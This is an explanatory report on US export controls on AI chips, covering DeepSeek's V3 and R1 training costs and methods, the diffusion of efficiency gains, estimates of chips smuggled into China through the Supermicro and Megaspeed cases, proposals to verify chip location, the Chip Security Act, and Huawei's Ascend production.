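DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster, which DeepSeek owned rather than rented. On the cost estimates that Zhao and colleagues use, the network for 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, more than the entire reported training cost. The chips, at an illustrative $25,000 each, would add about $51 million.

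Analysts at Bank of America called the claim misleading because it omitted research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which had listed the omissions itself. The mistake was mostly to compare the cost of one run with the entire budgets of American companies, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, pointed out in an essay two days after the market fell. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", according to extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's final run was about four to nine times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than the hundredfold savings some people imagined.

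### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error. The model received questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each, showing its working. A program gave credit for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and for following the required format, but the working was not graded.

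The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares the reward *r* for each answer with the rewards for the whole group of 16:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step. The model learns nothing about correctness from a question that it always gets right or always gets wrong. The usual alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Using the group's average removes the need to train that second model.

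R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. The answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the base model again on about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning and 200,000 other examples. The final stage was another round of trial and error that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

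All this took 147,000 H800-hours on 512 chips, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate. That total excludes preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model and, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, a claim OpenAI disputes.

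DeepSeek compared its models with American ones on a range of tests, including these (percent correct):

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
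| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at mathematics and at fixing software, but it was behind in science and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

### Whether the controls had failed

The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it. According to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, experts had told Reuters that the 2022 rules would barely slow China's AI progress. V3 supports that judgement. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because that rule had been in force for only 14 months when V3 came out and did not affect chips already in China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that China had at least a dozen major supercomputers with large numbers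 of Nvidia chips that were legal when they were bought.

The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates competition with China, partly blamed Nvidia. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's staff had undermined the controls by helping DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" on the H800. If he is right, some of the efficiency that seemed to defeat the controls came from an American company's help. But the letter gives little detail about what Nvidia's staff did. It quotes Nvidia's records on the "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million chip-hours, and both passages appear word for word in DeepSeek's public report on V3. Someone at Nvidia could simply have been summarizing that report.

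Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000. Liang, a co-author, is the company's founder, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The paper doesn't name the policy, though American export controls are the obvious candidate. DeepSeek may not have planned to buy 16,384 chips, which is the limit of the design, but with that many it could have put eight times as much compute into a model in the same 57 days.

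The paper also includes a calculation of how fast V3 could run on newer hardware. To generate a token, V3 must send data to the experts and back in each of its 61 layers. Over a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip, this limits it to about 67 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 newer chips at 900 gigabytes per second, would raise the limit to about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical best cases. The 18-fold difference matters a great deal for reasoning models, which generate long chains of working, but the 2023 rule bars GB200 chips from China.

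### Who gains from efficiency

Better methods let DeepSeek do more with its chips, but they do the same for its competitors. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model a year before V3:

compute = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(compute)

The function f_h describes how much compute a given sum buys, and f_a describes how well a model trained with that compute performs. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that any given budget buys a better model. This also benefits the biggest spenders, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, even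 as older ones spread.

V3 illustrates both. Its methods let a company with 2,048 H800s train a model roughly as good as GPT-4o. A company with 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest American clusters at the time, could use the same methods to repeat the whole run in about 28 hours. Or it could train for the same 57 days with 49 times as much compute, provided it kept that many chips equally busy.

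Export controls act on f_h by making compute more expensive or unobtainable for Chinese developers, but they do not affect f_a as long as researchers publish their methods. When both sides know the same methods, efficiency gains benefit both and the gap in compute remains. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies increasingly keep their advances secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In that respect, DeepSeek's openness helped its rivals, because American laboratories could combine its published methods with their own unpublished ones.

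This argument protects a lead better than it protects a threshold. In the image-classification research that Pilz and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach any given level about 30 months later:

9 months × log₂(10) ≈ 30 months

Language models may improve at a different pace, but as long as methods keep improving and spreading, the delay will end. If Washington wants to keep China from getting a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon, the access effect will eventually put it within China's reach unless the controls also get tighter.

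The performance effect also weakens when a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further progress is worth almost nothing, so followers can catch up completely. But even a small lead can be worth a great deal when the value lies in beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and litigation as examples, and some military uses probably belong with them.

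### Whether scarcity bred the innovation

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing resources more efficiently. DeepSeek's papers offer some support for this. Zhao and colleagues present the four-server limit and the avoidance of tensor parallelism as responses to the H800's weaknesses, and engineers with H100s would have had less reason to use either.

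The larger savings are harder to attribute to the controls. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020 and that the French company Mistral put one in a language model in January 2024. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, though DeepSeek was the first to publish a large open model trained that way. A laboratory worried mainly about slow links would have hesitated to use a mixture of experts, since it increases the traffic between chips. The architecture saves computation, which costs money everywhere. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe V3 as an answer to the "exorbitant costs" that keep small teams out of the field, and a start-up would have faced those costs even without export controls.

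McKay's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* reports that Amodei maintained DeepSeek's gains were on trend. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes him as writing that the field constantly comes up with ideas, large and small, that make models more efficient. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. With a nine-month halving time, as for image classifiers, V3 would be about half the price of those models. It seems to have been between a ninth and a quarter of the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either language models improve faster than image classifiers did, which is likely, or DeepSeek beat the trend, but the prices are too rough to tell which.

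Scarcity also slows the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Zhao and colleagues call thorough experiments on full-size models prohibitively expensive, and say they tested each technique on small models before one complete run. With more chips, they could have run more experiments. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but nobody has produced evidence that China ended up with better models than it would have had with free access to H100s.

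Publishing R1 and its training method did more to weaken the controls than chip scarcity did. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times. In a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American, Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, in language models. A Chinese laboratory with few chips can now start from a finished model and a proven training method. Pilz and colleagues had warned that releasing a model's parameters lets others bypass the compute barrier entirely.

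### The predictions of January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. The company replied the same day that serving DeepSeek's users would require more chips, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). In its statement to Quartz, Nvidia added that DeepSeek had used "fully export control compliant" computing power. Nvidia had a commercial interest in both claims, since it wanted customers to keep buying and Washington to leave its Chinese sales alone.

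Nvidia was right about demand. Chinese companies rushed to order H20s in the following months, and high-bandwidth memory ran short later in the year. Cheaper models led people to use more AI, and reasoning models like R1 further increased demand for computing power.

Amodei reached the opposite conclusion to Brookings and called the controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* mentions that he had argued for stronger controls before R1 appeared. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, but outsiders cannot check his figures for Anthropic's costs.

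He made two forecasts. One was that R1 had appeared at a "crossover point", when reasoning training was so new that several companies could afford to do it well, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. The reasoning is sound, because R1's reinforcement learning cost a twentieth of its base model's training, which left a lot of room to scale it up. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, also lists sufficient computing power as one of the method's three requirements. But "rapidly" was too strong, since six months later AI Frontiers still found that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

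Amodei's other forecast was that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. That period has another year to run, so the forecast cannot yet be judged. "Millions of chips" is also a vague threshold, since by CSIS's projection China already had 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, but many were weak and they were spread across many companies.

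Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that China could steal the first such models. One replied that China would probably still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. If that is right, the controls would matter most after training, when a country has to run the finished model.

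## Smuggled chips and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Since October 2022, the US has required a licence to sell Nvidia's H100 to China, and it extended the requirement to the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Some Chinese companies bought smuggled chips instead. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate depends heavily on two cases whose central allegations are unproven. One concerns men linked to the American server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

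### How chips leave the legal supply chain

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many change hands several times. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into machines. A few large distributors sell machines to small resellers around the world, who sell them to the final customers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that tracking every chip through this network is infeasible because the sales involve too many companies and countries.

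*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main routes for smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies in other countries buy fairly small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, which orders chips in bulk from server makers or Nvidia and sends some of them on to China. Sellers have more trouble recognising the cloud company as a front because it runs data centres and has a plausible reason to want thousands of chips.

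Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not avoid information to stay ignorant. The law also binds foreign resellers. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but the Justice Department can try them only if they are extradited. American officials can do even less about the final sale, because trading in these chips is legal inside China.

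Most of the checking therefore falls to sellers, who lose money whenever they turn a customer away but sometimes do so anyway. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for users in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

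BIS has few people and little money to check on chips after a sale. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Congress has since given the agency another $44 million. The Trump administration has asked for a total budget of $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export-control workforce. Most investigations take years, so smuggled chips may run in China for years before prosecutors charge anyone.

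### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board and worked in business development. They accuse him and two other men of sending the company's servers to China through a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which has begun an internal investigation.

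The $2.5 billion figure that news reports usually give for the scheme is the value of the servers that went to Company-1. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but gives no specific figure for any other period. It also alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. If "most" means at least half, the total sent to China would be $1.25 billion or more.

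Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. About half are B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which are each more than twice as fast as an H100. At the same ratio, $1.25 billion would be about 70,000 H100e and $510 million about 29,000. The lowest figure is 14 times the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even if prosecutors can prove only the $510 million they have specified, this one scheme supplied enough chips in two months for several leading Chinese laboratories.

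Avellar and Grunewald report that the indictment also accuses the defendants of showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have visited the right building, counted the right number of machines and still missed the diversion. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so it had already become suspicious by then.

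### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth, containing at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the remaining processors, which number some 50,000 and are worth about $1.7 billion.

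Some of the missing processors could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not see. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all 50,000 of them reached China. Megaspeed appears to be separate from Company-1 in the Supermicro indictment, so the two cases probably involve different chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed is also alleged to have secretly been a Chinese company. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data centre elsewhere. If Megaspeed was Chinese, some of its purchases could have broken the rules even if all the chips stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese customers, but this is weaker evidence of a violation because American rules generally allowed it at the time.

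In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, a researcher who favours tighter controls, summarises further details that the New York Times reported in November 2026. About three weeks after the October 2023 rule, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips.

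This history contains several warning signs that oblige a seller to ask questions, but it does not establish who controlled Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, examined the company's ownership and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers. He suggests that one was Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Sellers did not need a licence to supply Aivres, because the rules did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed therefore had limited effect while Nvidia's customers could still supply it.

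### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed they were. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement. Senators also asked him about his relationship with Alice Huang, who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

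Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. In June 2025, Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and could not control where its chips went after a sale.

His admission confirms that smuggling happens, which the court cases had already made hard to doubt, but leaves open how many chips went to China and whether Megaspeed sent any. McGuire considers the number of chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, and he found Huang's answers about it evasive.

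Whether Nvidia broke the law depends largely on what it knew between 2024 and June 2025. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

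### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion method starts with chips that left legitimate sellers, and its resale method starts with the market for smuggled chips in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the diversion method, the researchers added up the chips in cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips were diverted or missing. The total was about 282,000 H100e, almost nine-tenths of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The researchers cite a plea deal for only one figure, the 1,776 H100s in a case involving the company Hao Global.

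They then corrected for two problems that pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so they assumed that about 80 percent of the reported quantity was accurate. Much smuggling also goes unnoticed, so they assumed that investigators and journalists had found only about 25 percent of it. A simple version of the calculation is:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

The published median for this method is much lower, at 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI also discounted individual cases. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Using the middle of each range gives:

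Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

All other cases: about 30,000

Total: 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The remaining difference arises because Epoch AI took the median of many simulated results instead of multiplying middle values. For each result, it drew a random value for every uncertain quantity.

The result of this calculation depends most on the detection rate. It would be about 190,000 H100e if investigators and journalists had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and about 1.5 million if they had found 10 percent. This range covers nearly all of the method's published 90 percent interval, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its 25 percent detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

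The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It then allows for chips that bypass these sellers because the final user arranges the import itself:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and estimated that sellers handled about 82 percent of the trade. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of these ranges is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

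75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

A few very large sellers could push the total far higher. For example, during the H20 ban in 2025, a seller called Gate of the Era reportedly moved almost $400 million of chips in about three months. The resale method's estimate therefore has a wide interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e for both years together, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two methods, giving more weight to diversion, and estimated 660,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is probably too narrow. Averaging the methods should narrow it only if their errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Both methods draw on some of the same news reports, and some of the servers on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

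### Other evidence on the scale

CNAS and ChinaTalk had made earlier estimates, which Epoch AI converted into the same unit:

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

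The gap is smaller when the estimates are in chips. The earlier figures total about 378,000 chips for the two years, and Epoch AI's total about 466,000. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the type of chip. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, an assumption supported by both the Supermicro indictment and reporting from China, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

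The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It warned that this information was patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

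Trade and procurement records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what sellers claim. The largest discrepancy is between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia found in its data centres, many of them in Malaysia. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of the sales in the Supermicro indictment.

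C4ADS then searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. These records can't confirm a total in the hundreds of thousands, because they cover a short period and a small group of buyers, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. They are more useful for identifying buyers, most of which had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Smuggling therefore appears to reach the users BIS cited when it introduced the controls, even if they buy few chips.

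### How much the smuggled chips matter

Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Smuggling would have raised that by about 55 percent. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and more than half at the high end. Smuggling on that scale would be a serious problem for a policy meant to limit China's supply.

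The same 660,000 H100e was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the US company xAI had at the time. This was small compared with the US total, so China remained far behind even with the smuggled chips. If the computing needs of large models double every 6 to 10 months, 55 percent more compute equals about four to six months of growth. Smuggling shortened the delay the controls could cause, but it did not supply enough compute to eliminate that delay.

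The smuggled chips are also spread across many buyers, which national totals don't show. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A broker who called himself William arranged a larger sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese appliance company, which is more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. But nobody has shown that smugglers delivered anything close to 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American clusters in early 2025, to a single laboratory.

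### Price and reliability

Chinese buyers usually pay a premium to cover the risk that smugglers take. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. William's order cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, while the manufacturer's price in two other cases works out to about $25,000 per chip. These prices include the servers that hold the chips.

Even after the mark-up, smuggled chips could be cheap for the computing speed they provided. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 44,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about $23,000 per H100e, compared with the roughly $82,000 that Chinese companies had paid for the same speed in legal H20s. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI estimated the number of chips and companies bought H20s largely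 for their memory. But a company that wanted to train models had a good reason to buy smuggled chips.

Smuggled supply is less dependable. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, and it called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure" as systems grow larger and more complex. Nvidia has an interest in making smuggled chips sound useless, but its point about complexity is reasonable. Although a laboratory can replace a faulty card from a local seller, it will have more trouble running a cluster of tens of thousands of chips without the manufacturer's support, or planning one around deliveries that investigators might stop.

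Smaller users seem to have only modest difficulty getting controlled chips. CNAS cites several Chinese resellers and start-ups who told reporters that the chips were easy to get. It also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If chips had been severely scarce in China then, rents should have been higher.

The smuggling trade may have changed since 2025. Epoch AI notes that investigators have disrupted several large operations, while Washington has loosened some of the controls that made smuggling profitable. Neither development is much help in estimating how many smuggled chips have arrived in 2026.

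### Checking a chip's location

Several proposals would have chips help prove where they are. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with an authenticated identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

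maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The reply time is divided by 2 because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The servers therefore have to be fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be. Satellite positioning would be less useful because its signals do not penetrate data centres well and are easy to fake.

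This check would have addressed one weakness exposed by the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no working chip to reply. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that it provides little information while chips are being shipped or stored. A smuggler could also leave a chip disconnected, and when it failed to reply, officials would still have to find out whether it was in China, in a warehouse or broken.

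In its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges signal-based location checks the most practical option when physical inspections back them up. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. For example, a chip's location is useful only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore wants a single body to record each chip's intended location and keep that record current, even after several resales.

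IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET describes the cost of a more extensive system, in which a certified third party runs the servers, as feasible but "non-trivial". Either would probably cost little compared with the billions of dollars involved in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

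### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some means of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). In July, lawmakers moved to add the act to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

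Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. Congressional leaders needed only his approval by then to include them in the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the chip measures to become law by the end of the year. The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to a May announcement from Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The rewards could raise the detection rate without any change to the chips.

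The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's position is hard to establish from Foster's recollection alone, but CSET and IAPS also consider the technology feasible.

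Nvidia publicly objects on grounds of trust, saying it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the act explicitly forbids these. That overstates the passage it quotes, which only bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. The passage doesn't stop a company from adding one voluntarily. It also doesn't settle whether foreign customers would still trust American chips with such controls built in, a question that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises.

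Other critics think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case gives this concern some weight. The department could also accept a company's own declarations about where its chips are, which would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

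The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it applies only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after that, so it would not cover chips already smuggled into China. It also would not require a way to switch off a chip that later turns up there, so the buyer could keep using it even if investigators traced the seller.

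## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits on making them

China's longer-term answer to the controls, beyond stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips, is to make its own. The United States has tried to prevent that too, by withholding the machines and memory that production requires. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on SMIC to manufacture them. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will probably ship about 1.5 million in 2026. Many of the parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, and the supply is running out, so these figures overstate Huawei's ability to compete with Nvidia.

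### Controls on machines and memory

China was already cut off from ASML's EUV machines when the October 2022 rule restricted what American companies could supply to advanced Chinese plants. Foreign toolmakers could have taken over that business, so Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their exports too. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September and has tightened its rules several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

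The allied rules are narrower than the American ones and come later. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of certain machines to all of China, but they have not copied the American restrictions on particular plants and uses (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*). According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), allied governments often take six months to match a new American control, or never do, and Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime.

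The American rules had gaps as well. In 2024 the US toolmaker Lam Research could not ship an etching chamber to an advanced Chinese plant from the United States, but it could legally ship the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia if no American took part. Rules that depend on how a machine is used are also hard to enforce once it is in China. An automated track carries wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, between two neighbouring SMIC plants. One plant is on the Entity List, while the other can import advanced tools because it says it makes only older kinds of chip. Nobody outside SMIC can easily check which plant uses the tools. Huawei has built a network of factories in a similar way. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

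BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls on 2 December 2024. A shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output even if SMIC can make enough processors.

### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

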